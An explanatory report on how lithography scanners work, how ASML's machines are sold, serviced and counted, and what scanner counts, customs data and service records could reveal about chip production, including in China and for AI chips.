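# What lithography machines, and the companies that service them, reveal about chip production

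## How lithography machines make chips, and who supplies and maintains them

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that uses light to print a circuit pattern onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The machine that does the printing is called a scanner. Very few companies build scanners, and one of them, ASML of the Netherlands, sells nearly all of the advanced ones. Few chipmakers can afford the best models, and ASML's engineers maintain the machines for years after the sale. Scanners are therefore easier to track than most industrial equipment, which makes them a promising source of evidence about where companies make leading-edge chips and how many they make. Leading-edge chips are logic chips of the 7-nanometre class and finer, and the most advanced memory chips. They include the processors that train and run large AI systems.

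### Printing one layer after another

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, with transistors at the bottom and wiring above. A fab (a chip factory) repeats the same steps to make each layer, and ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, lists them in order. The fab deposits a film of material on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The scanner exposes the resist. The fab then bakes and develops the resist, etches away the material it no longer covers, sometimes fires ions into the silicon to tune its electrical properties, and strips off the remaining resist. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, compares the exposure to developing a photograph and notes that a fab repeats it dozens of times per wafer. Turning a blank wafer into finished chips can take six months.

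Inside the scanner, light passes through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer. A lens then shrinks the image, usually fourfold, onto the wafer. Each exposure covers a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres. The mask and wafer move past a slit of light at the same time until the field is complete, and the machine then moves the wafer to expose the next field. About a hundred fields cover a standard 300-millimetre wafer. A wafer pass is one trip through the machine that exposes every field once.

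ASML's NXT:2100i, a recent model, processes 295 wafers an hour, or about one every twelve seconds, according to Tom's Hardware in *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. The machine places each new layer over an earlier one to within 1.3 nanometres, an accuracy engineers call overlay. If the layers are too far out of line, wires miss the contacts beneath them and the chip fails.

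### Why finer features need shorter light or more exposures

A formula known as the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature that a scanner can print:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the narrowest line. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process, from the shape of the illumination to the chemistry of the resist. For dense parallel lines printed in a single exposure, k₁ has a physical lower limit of 0.25.

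The formula thus offers three ways to print finer lines, and the industry has used all of them. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 248 nanometres or, in the better machines, 193. The best DUV machines, immersion scanners, also hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35; in air it could not exceed 1. With values of 193, 1.35 and 0.25, the formula gives about 36 nanometres, which is too coarse for the most advanced chips. The tightest wires in the "7-nanometre" generation are about 20 nanometres wide, though the generation's name matches no dimension on the chip.

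Multi-patterning lets a fab print finer patterns than the scanner can resolve in one exposure. The fab splits the pattern of one layer between two masks, each with lines spaced widely enough for the scanner to resolve. It exposes and etches the first set of lines, coats the wafer again, and prints the second set in the gaps. Three or four rounds produce even finer patterns. Each extra round takes more machine time and raises the chance of a defect, because it has to line up with the earlier rounds. According to Tom's Hardware, a 7-nanometre process takes up to 34 patterning steps with deep ultraviolet (DUV) alone, compared with nine with extreme ultraviolet.

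Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) instead uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the DUV figure. A laser hits 50,000 drops of molten tin every second, each about 30 micrometres across, and turns them into a plasma that emits this light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine keeps the light's whole path in a vacuum and uses extremely smooth mirrors in place of lenses. Standard EUV machines have a numerical aperture of 0.33 and print lines of 13 nanometres in one exposure. A newer type, High-NA EUV, has a numerical aperture of 0.55 and prints lines of about 8 nanometres.

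A leading-edge fab that uses EUV also needs a fleet of DUV scanners. Chipmakers use EUV for the finest and most critical layers of a chip, and immersion DUV scanners for somewhat coarser ones. Dry scanners, which have no water film, print the remaining layers, some of which need only the old 365-nanometre light of a mercury lamp. ASML says DUV machines print the majority of layers in microchips, and Tom's Hardware finds the same even for chips of the 3-nanometre generation.

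Sources disagree about how far a fab can get without EUV. SMIC, a large Chinese contract chipmaker, has made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei with immersion scanners and multi-patterning. For 5 nanometres and below, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, see no current alternative to ASML's machines. Tom's Hardware says multi-patterning can reach even 5 nanometres, but at enormous cost. The disagreement is mostly about economics, since Gilli and colleagues themselves say the DUV route becomes "progressively less competitive" rather than impossible. An EUV scanner in a fab is therefore strong evidence of leading-edge production, but a fab without one could still be making leading-edge chips, slowly and with more waste.

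### Vendors, prices and buyers

ASML is the only company that sells EUV scanners. In immersion scanners it has one established rival, Nikon of Japan. Van Gerven (2025) put ASML's share of the immersion market at roughly 90 percent in *Nikon aims to challenge ASML’s dominance in ArF immersion*. (ArF refers to the argon fluoride laser used in 193-nanometre machines.) Nikon sold 11 immersion scanners in the year to March 2024. In its fiscal year 2026 it sold none, and only three dry ArF machines, as van Gerven (2026) reports in *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business*. ASML's share of recent immersion sales is therefore close to 100 percent.

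Part of the reason is compatibility, since a new scanner has to align its layers with those an ASML machine has already printed. Van Gerven considers this a hard problem for Nikon. Nikon also depended heavily on Intel, which once accounted for 80 percent of its ArF orders, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nikon plans to undercut ASML on price*. Nikon now promises lower prices and plans to deliver a prototype of a new immersion platform, compatible with ASML's machines, by 2027. For now, its importance lies in the older machines that chipmakers already own, which a list of ASML's sales would not include.

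Canon, the third established supplier, makes optical machines for coarser layers but no 193-nanometre scanners. Since 2023 it has also offered nanoimprint machines, which press a pattern into the resist like a stamp. They cost only $15 to $20 million each, but contact with the wafer causes defects, and no major maker of logic chips has committed to using them for volume production.

The comparison below covers ASML's recent models of the three types of scanner that matter most at the leading edge. The immersion price is an average from Digital Citizen's *Nikon wants to challenge ASML with cheaper chipmaking tools*, and the other prices come from Tom's Hardware.

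| | High-NA EUV | Standard EUV | Immersion DUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 13.5 nm | 13.5 nm | 193 nm |
| Finest line in one exposure | 8 nm | 13 nm | about 36 nm (theoretical limit) |
| Wafers per hour | 175 | 220 | 295 |
| Quoted price | $380 million | $180 million | $82.5 million |
| ASML's sales in 2025 | 4 | 44 | 131 |

The quoted price of $180 million for a standard EUV scanner looks too low. ASML's EUV revenue in 2025 was €11.6 billion for 48 machines, or about €240 million each, and the four High-NA machines raise that average only a little. In 2026, SK Hynix ordered roughly 30 EUV systems for $7.9 billion, or about $263 million each. Anyone who used the $180 million price to estimate the number of machines in that order would get 44, about 50% too many.

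ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines and around 130 immersion machines that year, and that it planned to raise its capacity for both by 30 percent for 2027.

Only a few companies buy the most advanced machines. TSMC of Taiwan is the leading manufacturer of chips designed by other companies. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States are the three big makers of DRAM, the working memory of computers; Samsung also makes logic chips. Intel received the first High-NA scanner in December 2023 and plans to use High-NA for its next generation of processors, while TSMC has said it will do without it for at least its next two generations. SMIC and other Chinese firms buy only DUV machines, but in large numbers. Chinese customers bought an estimated 70 percent of ASML's immersion scanners in 2024, when they were stockpiling ahead of export limits, and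 ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its total sales in 2026, as Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*.

### Why a scanner cannot be sold and forgotten

The delivery of an EUV scanner is alone hard to hide. The machine weighs about 180 tonnes and, by VerWey's account, travels in 40 containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Intel says that assembling one High-NA machine on site took 250 engineers and six months. High-NA scanners are also so large that existing fab buildings need substantial changes to house them.

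Heat, vibration and contamination gradually push a running scanner out of tolerance. ASML's finance chief says that even a change of a thousandth of a degree can matter when the work demands nanometre accuracy. Much of the correction is automatic. Measuring machines check the printed wafers, and ASML's software calculates adjustments for each exposure and sends them back to the scanner. But according to Gilli and colleagues, an EUV machine keeps working only as long as ASML keeps supplying parts, new software and engineers, who work twelve-hour shifts inside customers' fabs. ASML has around 10,000 customer support staff. New engineers train for close to a year, in Taiwan, the United States and Germany, before they work on a machine unsupervised, and some of the skill they need isn't in any manual. One engineer could tell from a barely perceptible warp in a cooling hose that it was going to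 fail. If the hose had burst, the whole machine would have stopped.

That account concerns EUV machines. Older DUV machines are simpler and less delicate, but their owners also keep returning to the vendor. ASML says that about 95 percent of the systems it sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, a model from the early 1990s, are still running, and ASML has been redesigning their obsolete electronics so the machines can last until at least 2035. Customers also sell scanners they no longer need. ASML refurbishes and services many of these, but a sale record from 2005 does not reliably show where a scanner is now.

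After the sale, the vendor also changes what a machine can do. The standard EUV model in the table first shipped at 195 wafers an hour, and in 2025 ASML upgraded machines already in customers' fabs to 220. An outsider who knows only the model and the year of delivery would underestimate the upgraded machines' capacity by more than a tenth. Service and upgrades brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales, so it has its own commercial reasons to track its installed base, the machines at customers' sites.

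### What China may buy

China has never been able to buy an EUV scanner, and the Netherlands has blocked sales since 2019 under American pressure. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one had reached China anyway; ASML denied it, and no evidence is public. Since late 2023 ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export its newer immersion scanners, the NXT:2000i and later models, and in September 2024 the Netherlands extended the requirement to the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The licence requirement still allows some sales, and in October 2025 heise online's *Lithography systems* listed a version of the 1980i among the machines ASML could sell to China. Chinese buyers can also still buy dry DUV scanners. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would go further and target both the sale and the servicing of immersion scanners. The Dutch government told parliament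 in November 2026 that it opposed the bill's reach beyond American borders, as Ma (2026) reports in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*.

### What an outsider could learn from scanners

A count of lithography scanners, with their locations, shows most directly where chips are made. It also puts a ceiling on how many can be made, since no fab can expose more wafers than its scanners can handle. It gives only partial evidence of what kind of chips they are. An EUV scanner suggests leading-edge production, but the same model of immersion scanner can print a simple layer in one exposure or part of a 7-nanometre layer in several.

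Service records can help show how much a fab actually makes, rather than how much it could make. Scanners in constant use wear out parts, while uninstalled ones need no servicing, so engineers' visits and parts shipments may show which scanners are working and roughly how heavily they are used. The data that scanners record are the most direct evidence of production. A log of every wafer pass would give the quantity almost directly, and the pattern of exposures might reveal the kind of chip. However, chipmakers have more reason to keep these logs private than any of the other evidence.

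## Counting the machines and knowing where they are

Nobody outside ASML has a complete list of its scanners. Outsiders piece one together from the company's sales figures, customs tables, chipmakers' announcements and analysts' models of individual fabs. The table below gives the current counts. The EUV counts come from ASML and are reasonably consistent with its past sales. The figures for China are much less reliable, although they matter more for judging what China can produce.

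| | Count | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines in use worldwide | 314 | ASML, spring 2026 |
| EUV machines retired | 26 | ASML, spring 2026 |
| EUV machines in China | none | ASML; US officials have voiced doubts |
| EUV machines sold in 2025 | 48 | ASML's sales figures |
| Standard EUV machines planned for 2026 and 2027 | about 65 and 85 | ASML's production plans |
| Immersion scanners in China | about 340 to 350 | Estimates of unclear origin |
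| ASML machines of all kinds in China | about 1,400 | Probably ASML's China management, 2023 |

### ASML's sales figures

ASML publishes its unit sales every quarter. For 2025, ASML (2026) reported selling 300 new and 27 used lithography machines, down from 380 and 38 the year before. The number of machines fell by more than a fifth, yet total revenue rose by almost 16 percent. In its annual report, ASML explains that it sold more EUV and immersion machines and fewer of the cheaper dry ones. A combined count of all machine types would therefore have shown a decline in a year when deliveries of leading-edge equipment grew.

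ASML's quarterly press releases do not split the total by type, but its annual reports and investor presentations do. Financial data services copy those figures. Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)*, for example, lists 44 EUV and 129 immersion machines for 2024. The total itself also depends on the document. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives 535 systems sold in 2025, while the press release gives 327. The other 208 are most likely machines that measure and inspect wafers rather than print chip patterns on them.

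The date of a sale can also differ from the date of delivery. ASML books a sale once the machine has passed its acceptance tests, which take place either in ASML's factory before shipping or in the customer's fab months after delivery. Intel received the first High-NA scanner in December 2023, but ASML's first two High-NA sales appear in the figures for 2024. In 2022 ASML saved time by shipping EUV machines early and finishing the tests on site, which delayed sales across the whole EUV line. It shipped more than 50 EUV machines that year and booked only 40. Over several years such differences mostly cancel out, but in a single year shipments and sales can differ by a dozen machines.

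ASML also breaks its sales down by country, but sources disagree on what China's 33 percent share in 2025 measures. Tom's Hardware reports it as a share of machines sold, while Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) reports it as a share of revenue. Thirty-three percent of the 327 machines would be about 108, but 33 percent of revenue would mean many more, because Chinese customers cannot buy EUV scanners and buy only cheaper models.

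ASML earned about €24.5 billion from machines in 2025, including €11.6 billion from EUV, which leaves €12.9 billion for everything else. If China's share of machine sales matched its share of total sales, Chinese customers spent about €8.1 billion on machines, equal to 63 percent of the non-EUV total. If they also bought the same mix of non-EUV models as everyone else, they received roughly 175 of the 279 non-EUV scanners. Caixin Global's reading is more likely to be right, because ASML reports its regional shares by value.

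A national total also doesn't show which companies bought the machines. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China Committee, warned in a letter that ASML planned to begin shipping some DUV machines to China as early as that autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). *ASML 26Q3业绩爆表 光刻机供不应求扩产再提速* (2026), a Chinese financial news item from CFi.CN, reports that ASML's revenue from mainland China more than doubled between the second and third quarters, and that its worldwide immersion sales rose by 17 machines. The shipments Moolenaar warned about may account for part of that increase. But American, Taiwanese and South Korean orders were also strong, so we can't assume that all 17 extra machines went to China, and the figures don't show which Chinese fabs received any that did.

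### Customs tables and second-hand machines

Customs records can narrow down where the machines are. China's customs service publishes monthly import tables that list, for each product code, the number of machines, their declared value, their country of origin and the importer's home province. The country of origin distinguishes ASML's Dutch machines from Nikon's and Canon's Japanese ones. The declared value hints at the type, since a new immersion scanner costs around $80 million and an older dry model costs a fraction of that.

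Average value is a weak clue to machine type when several machines arrive together. Ten Dutch scanners with an average value of $45 million could be five new immersion machines at $80 million and five dry ones at $10 million, or ten older immersion machines sold at a discount. The product code doesn't distinguish between these cases because it covers both immersion and dry machines.

Knowing the province can be almost enough to identify the buyer. YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, has its fabs in Hubei, and CXMT, its main maker of DRAM, has its headquarters in Anhui. The buyer is harder to identify in Shanghai and Beijing, which each have several large fabs. In Jiangsu, where SK Hynix and TSMC both have factories, and in Shaanxi, where Samsung has one, a new scanner may not be for a Chinese chipmaker. The table also records the province of the importer rather than of the fab, so a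 scanner that a Shanghai trading company imports for a customer in Wuhan appears under Shanghai.

Customs tables count machines when they arrive, while ASML's figures count them when customers accept them, so the two can disagree for a given quarter even when both are correct. Used machines cause a more lasting difference. A second-hand ASML scanner from a South Korean fab still has Dutch origin when it enters China, so Dutch-origin imports can exceed what ASML itself sold to Chinese customers. The excess is a hint of how many used machines China is buying.

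ASML makes only some of the sales in the second-hand market. The 38 used machines it sold in 2024 brought in €629 million, according to Stock Analysis, or about €16.6 million each. At that price, most were probably dry scanners or old immersion models. In the first half of 2026 it sold 17. Chipmakers also sell to each other, directly or through dealers, and those deals don't appear in ASML's sales. If both companies are in China, the machine doesn't cross a border, so it doesn't appear in customs records either. Resales inside China are therefore the hardest for an outsider to follow. Export limits make them more likely, because a company that can't import a scanner has to find one already in the country.

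Customs records can also miss a machine that is shipped in parts. Customs rules treat a dismantled machine as a whole machine if it arrives in one consignment, but modules that arrive separately fall under a code for parts, which also covers ordinary spares. An importer could therefore hide a scanner by splitting it across many shipments, though someone would still have to reassemble it.

### Announcements and models of individual fabs

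Companies sometimes disclose where a machine is and what it is used for. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel is using High-NA scanners in Oregon to print certain layers of some of its Panther Lake processors. This shows where some High-NA machines are and that they are making chips for sale, but not how many are there. Intel has also qualified the same layers on standard EUV machines, so taking one of these processors apart might not reveal which type of scanner printed those layers.

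Orders and budgets are vaguer. SK Hynix has ordered about 30 EUV systems, but they will arrive over time and could go to more than one fab. TSMC plans to spend $52 to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, according to Caixin Global, but that sum covers buildings and other equipment as well as scanners. Chinese chipmakers have the most reason to keep quiet, since announcing advanced capacity can invite sanctions.

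Analysts fill the gaps with fab-by-fab models. SEMI, the industry's trade association, sells a database of fabs, and several research firms maintain their own. A typical model starts with a fab's planned output in wafers per month and the type of chip it makes. The analyst estimates how many layers on each wafer need EUV or immersion, multiplies by the wafer output, and divides by what one scanner can process to estimate the number of machines. The analyst then corrects the estimate using construction progress, equipment budgets and conversations with suppliers.

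Of the four sources, only these models are meant to cover every fab, but they risk circular reasoning. If an analyst calculated a fab's scanner count from its assumed output, nobody can use that count to check the output. The check requires a count from another source, such as a delivery record or a visit. A model may also miss scanners that a chipmaker has bought and stored, because they add nothing to the output the analyst started from.

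### Checking the EUV total

ASML gave its count of EUV machines in a document that it circulated in Washington in spring 2026. It listed 314 in use and 26 out of service for good, which makes 340 in all. ASML's yearly sales offer a rough test of that number. Its annual reports give the following figures from 2018 onwards:

| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
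| 18 | 26 | 31 | 42 | 40 | 53 | 44 | 48 | 302 |

The sum falls 38 short of ASML's 340 because it leaves out machines from before 2018 and from early 2026. ASML sold about ten in 2017 and perhaps another 15 to 20 in earlier years, when chipmakers were still testing the technology. It planned to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, or roughly 16 a quarter, and wrote the document some time after an April meeting, so the total could include 10 to 25 machines from that year. Adding both groups gives between 337 and 357, a range that includes ASML's figure.

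The company's count might be low for several harmless reasons. ASML may have left out the earliest machines, which were pre-production models. A machine that a customer has bought but not yet installed may not count as "in use". Another unclear case is an EUV scanner that SMIC bought but that has never left the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. A photograph from March 2026 also shows a partly assembled research scanner, an EUV model, at imec, a chip research laboratory in Belgium. Whether ASML counted it that spring would depend on the definition of "in use".

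The count of 26 retired machines also fits the sales history if chipmakers have mostly retired the early models, because ASML sold about that many before 2018.

So the check supports ASML's total to within about ten machines. It would expose a claim that was wrong by 50, but it could not detect a single missing machine, which was what American officials were worried about in 2026.

The fleet is growing fast. In July, ASML was considering a 30 percent increase in capacity for 2028, on top of the 30 percent already planned for 2027. Together these would bring its yearly capacity to about 110 standard EUV machines and 220 immersion scanners. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that in October ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and the company was looking for ways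 to add more. If ASML carries out its plans, more than 500 EUV machines will be in use by the end of 2028. Deliveries should be a fair guide to the number of working machines in most of the world, because customers waiting for scanners have little reason to leave new ones in storage. They are a poorer guide in China, where companies stockpiled scanners ahead of export limits.

### How firm the Chinese figures are

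The figure of 350 immersion scanners in China appears in an essay by @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, a pseudonymous writer who claims 30 years' experience in lithography. The essay introduces it as "an estimated 350 in operation" and does not say whose estimate it is. The slightly lower figure of 340 has no clearer origin. The two may be versions of the same estimate, in which case their agreement proves nothing. (The match with ASML's worldwide total of 340 EUV machines is a coincidence.)

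@lithos_graphein also values the fleet at more than $25 billion. That is about $71 million a machine, close to the normal price of an immersion scanner, so the value is probably just the count multiplied by a price and doesn't independently support the count. @lithos_graphein opposes a ban on servicing these machines, arguing that it would hand the fleet to Chinese engineers to study, and a larger fleet makes that argument stronger.

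Recent sales make the number plausible. ASML sold 129 immersion scanners in 2024, and if 70 percent went to Chinese customers, as estimated in the previous section, China received about 90. Applying the 63 percent calculated above to ASML's 131 immersion sales in 2025 gives about 80 more. Those two years would then account for roughly 170 machines, almost half the supposed fleet. The other 180 would have to come from earlier sales, which is possible because ASML has sold immersion scanners since the 2000s and the Chinese buying surge began before 2024. According to Caixin Global, China's share of ASML's revenue rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third.

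This calculation rests on too many assumptions to distinguish 350 from 300 or 400. It also counts deliveries, whereas @lithos_graphein's figure is for machines in operation. Many of the machines were bought recently, some of them for stock, so the number running could be well below the number delivered. Both figures probably include scanners in the Chinese factories of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, and both leave out Nikon's immersion machines. Estimating what Chinese companies can produce would require subtracting the foreign-owned scanners and adding Nikon's, but no reliable public figure exists for either.

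The total of about 1,400 ASML machines in China is better sourced but less useful. It most likely comes from ASML's own China management, which in late 2023 spoke of close to 1,400 lithography and measuring machines combined. If so, the figure is now too low, because Chinese customers have bought several hundred machines since then. It also includes machines other than scanners. If scanners made up the same share of the Chinese fleet as of ASML's worldwide sales in 2025, about 850 of the 1,400 would be scanners, and most of those would be dry machines for coarser layers. The total is therefore a rough guide to how much Chinese fabs depend on ASML equipment, but a poor measure of their leading-edge capacity.

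### The 2026 dispute over an EUV machine in China

In a series of meetings in spring 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's senior executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). After a meeting in April, ASML drew up the document with its machine count, titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China", and distributed it to American officials, TechSpot reports. The matter became public in June, when Bloomberg reported on the meetings and the document.

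According to TechSpot's summary, ASML argued that none of the 340 machines, working or retired, was in China. It said it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across the fleet, because EUV scanners stay connected to the company. It also said customers could not remove or relocate a machine without its help, because moving one takes special equipment and procedures.

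The officials were not persuaded. Several of them, speaking anonymously, told Bloomberg that ASML was not acting in good faith and had exported EUV-related equipment to China, including special gear for transporting EUV machines. They declined to show any evidence, saying the information was sensitive. They did not claim to have proof that an EUV machine itself was in China. The Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's repeated questions about whether it had such proof.

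A list of machines can be used to check Lutnick's suspicion about a machine, but not the officials' claim about equipment. ASML denied both. It told Tom's Hardware that it had never shipped to China an EUV machine or any "component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". Read narrowly, that wording might not cover a frame or crane for moving the machine, which is not used *in* it. But TechSpot reports that ASML also denied shipping any EUV-specific equipment to China. The two sides may disagree about what counts as EUV-specific, since lifting and transport gear might suit large DUV modules as well as EUV ones. Outsiders can't tell without a list of the items in question.

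The public evidence about the machine itself favours ASML. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some industry observers doubted and even ridiculed the suspicion, largely because a 180-tonne scanner that fills several cargo planes is so hard to move unnoticed. A customer who had paid some €240 million for a new machine would also complain if it went astray. If a working machine left its fab, production there would suffer and ASML would lose its connection to the machine.

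A retired machine would be easier to divert, because it has no output for anyone to miss and ASML would not be surprised if it sent no data. ASML's argument about connectivity is therefore weak for these 26 machines, and the company has to rely on the difficulty of moving a scanner and on its own records of what happened to each one. It has not published those records or the machines' locations. This does not make the suspicion likely, since a retired scanner would still need parts, software and experienced engineers before it could print anything, but the disposal of old machines deserves more attention than the June reports gave it.

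Both sides also had interests at stake. The Trump administration was pressing ASML and the Dutch government over exports to China, and Gore-Langton notes that American officials had voiced the same suspicion before without producing evidence. ASML was defending its reputation and its remaining Chinese business. The officials did not explain why they had taken no public action against ASML if they believed it had broken the rules. They may have been protecting an intelligence source, or they may have had too little evidence to act.

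The Dutch foreign ministry neither confirmed nor rejected the claim, telling Reuters that it enforces the export rules strictly and "steps in where necessary" (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). Attention soon moved to the wider argument about export controls. Within a week of the first reports, Dutch ministers were in Washington for talks on the American bill to restrict ASML's sales, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, came away irritated (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). As of early December 2026, no evidence of an ASML EUV machine in China had become public.

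### What a complete ledger would prove

ASML's document gave totals, which nobody can check without knowing which machines were counted. A proper ledger would list every machine by serial number, with its location, its status and the date someone last confirmed both. Customers could then confirm their own entries, and export licences and customs records could confirm the deliveries. ASML could not hide a machine from this ledger unless a customer lied as well.

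Inspectors could also visit the machines. Checking a random sample would probably reveal large-scale diversion but miss a single theft. If one entry out of 314 were false and inspectors checked 80 machines, they would have a 25 percent chance of finding it. If ten entries were false, the same 80 visits would find at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. For EUV, inspectors could realistically check every machine, because a handful of companies own nearly all of them and keep them mainly in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan and Ireland.

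A ledger like that would show that every EUV scanner ASML ever built was outside China on the day of the check, but not that China had no EUV scanner. Shah and colleagues cite a Reuters report from December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in China. An American official with good evidence of an EUV machine in China and an ASML manager with a complete list of the company's own machines could therefore both be right. The ledger would also miss loose parts. Tom's Hardware considers it impossible to build a scanner from spare or scrap parts, because each machine has about 100,000 components, but parts could still help a Chinese team designing its own machine.

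A ledger of immersion scanners would be more valuable, because China makes its most advanced chips with them, but it would also be harder to compile. There are more of these machines, they are more widely spread and easier to move, and some have had several owners. Nikon would have to contribute its own list. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese fabs, and neither the owners nor the government has an obvious reason to grant it. Without such a ledger, ASML's service records are probably the closest thing to a current list, because an owner who wants parts or repairs has to tell the company where the machine is.

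## From machines to wafers to AI chips

Even with a complete list of scanners, estimating production requires assumptions about how fast the machines run, how often each wafer passes through them and what the fab is making. The calculation is simple, but chipmakers keep most of these inputs secret, and reasonable guesses can lead to answers that differ tenfold.

### The capacity formula

For any one type of scanner:

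wafers per year = machines × wafer passes per hour × 8,760 × productive share ÷ passes per finished wafer

good chips per year = wafers per year × chips per wafer × yield

Wafer passes per hour is the number of whole wafers one machine exposes in an hour of running, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The productive share is the fraction of those hours the machine spends exposing wafers the fab will sell, rather than sitting idle, being repaired or printing test wafers. Passes per finished wafer is the number of times a wafer goes through this type of scanner before it is complete, including the extra passes for multi-patterning. The number of chips per wafer depends on chip size, and yield is the share of chips that work.

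A hypothetical fab has ten immersion scanners, each running at 200 wafers an hour for 80 percent of the year. Together they make about 14 million passes a year. If each wafer needs 40 immersion passes, the fab can finish about 350,000 wafers a year, or 29,000 a month. With 60 large chips on each wafer and a yield of 50 percent, that comes to about 10.5 million good chips a year.

A leading-edge fab has several types of scanner, and each needs its own calculation. The type with the lowest result sets the limit, so a fab can have spare EUV machines and still be short of immersion scanners. Etching or deposition equipment may reach capacity before any of the scanners do.

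### Why scanners run below their rated speed

The easiest scanner speeds to find are the manufacturer's own ratings. ASML rates its older standard EUV model, the NXE:3600D, at 160 wafers an hour. For the current standard model, its annual report gives 220 in the product pages but 230 in an interview with the chief executive. The newest High-NA scanner is 60 percent faster than the previous High-NA model, which must therefore process about 110 wafers an hour.

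These ratings assume a particular dose, the amount of light energy that falls on each patch of resist. Because EUV light is scarce, a resist that needs twice the dose takes almost twice as long to expose. Chipmakers often accept the slower pace because a low dose leaves ragged edges on the finest features. Machines also lose time when they wait for wafers from earlier steps, change masks or stop for cleaning. If a layer comes out misaligned, the fab can strip the resist and print it again, which uses two passes for one layer.

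There is little evidence of how fast EUV machines run in production. In *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, Chen (2026) tried to infer a speed from SK Hynix's large EUV order. Chen took the order to be about 40 machines and assumed that half would support a planned 100,000 extra memory wafers a month, each with five EUV layers. Those 20 machines would have to make 500,000 passes a month, or 25,000 each, which is only 43 wafers an hour if they run 80 percent of the time. At 58 wafers an hour, 15 machines would be enough, so Chen reasoned that SK Hynix must expect a lower speed, or it would have ordered fewer.

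The inference depends heavily on how many machines SK Hynix will use for this expansion. If the order is for 30 machines, as usually reported, half would be 15, and the speed would be 58 wafers an hour. If only ten were for this expansion, it would be 87. SK Hynix may also have ordered some machines early for later expansion, since ASML has a waiting list. Chen's calculation makes an actual speed near 200 hard to believe, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 45 from 85.

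In a March 2026 podcast interview, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, assumed that a machine processes 75 wafers an hour with 90 percent uptime. At that rate, each machine makes about 590,000 passes a year, compared with 1.7 million at the rated speed of 220 wafers an hour and the same uptime.

Output per machine also changes over time and varies between owners. According to Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*, TSMC's EUV fleet has grown about tenfold since 2019, while the number of wafers it processes with EUV has grown more than thirtyfold. Each machine now processes about three times as many wafers, partly because newer models are faster and partly because TSMC has cut downtime. AnandTech's *TSMC* reported TSMC's estimate, from the early years of EUV production, that it had half of all active EUV machines but had made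 60 percent of all EUV wafers. By that estimate, the average TSMC machine had produced about one and a half times as many wafers as a competitor's.

### What the world's EUV machines could make, and what they do make

ASML counts 314 working EUV machines. At 90 percent uptime, they would make 396 million passes a year if each processed 160 wafers an hour, and 569 million at 230 an hour. Patel says a 3-nanometre logic wafer has about 70 lithography layers, of which 20 need EUV. Chen gives four EUV layers for the DRAM generation called 1b and five for the next one, 1c. The fleet could therefore produce 20 to 28 million wafers a year if it made only 3-nanometre logic, or 79 to 114 million if it made only 1c memory.

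Actual output is far lower. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates it for logic chips by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, then scaling the result up on the assumption that TSMC has about 90 percent of world capacity. Epoch's quarterly figures for 2025 add up to 1.4 million wafers of the 3-nanometre class and 2.4 million of the 5-nanometre class. Its figures for TSMC's 3-nanometre shipments are only 4 to 13 percent higher than those from SemiAnalysis.

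A 7-nanometre process needs nine EUV passes per wafer and a 3-nanometre process needs 20, so about 14 is plausible for a 5-nanometre process. On that assumption, all these logic wafers together took 62 million passes, or 11 to 16 percent of what the fleet could do at its rated speeds. Memory production used some of the remaining capacity, but memory makers publish too little to say how much.

TSMC is a cleaner test because it makes no DRAM. By Epoch's estimates, it shipped 1.3 million 3-nanometre and 2.2 million 5-nanometre wafers in 2025, which would have taken about 56 million EUV passes. Tom's Hardware puts TSMC's fleet at 130 machines in mid-2024 and around 200 more recently. If the 2025 average was between those two figures, each machine made 280,000 to 430,000 passes, or 32 to 49 for every hour of the year.

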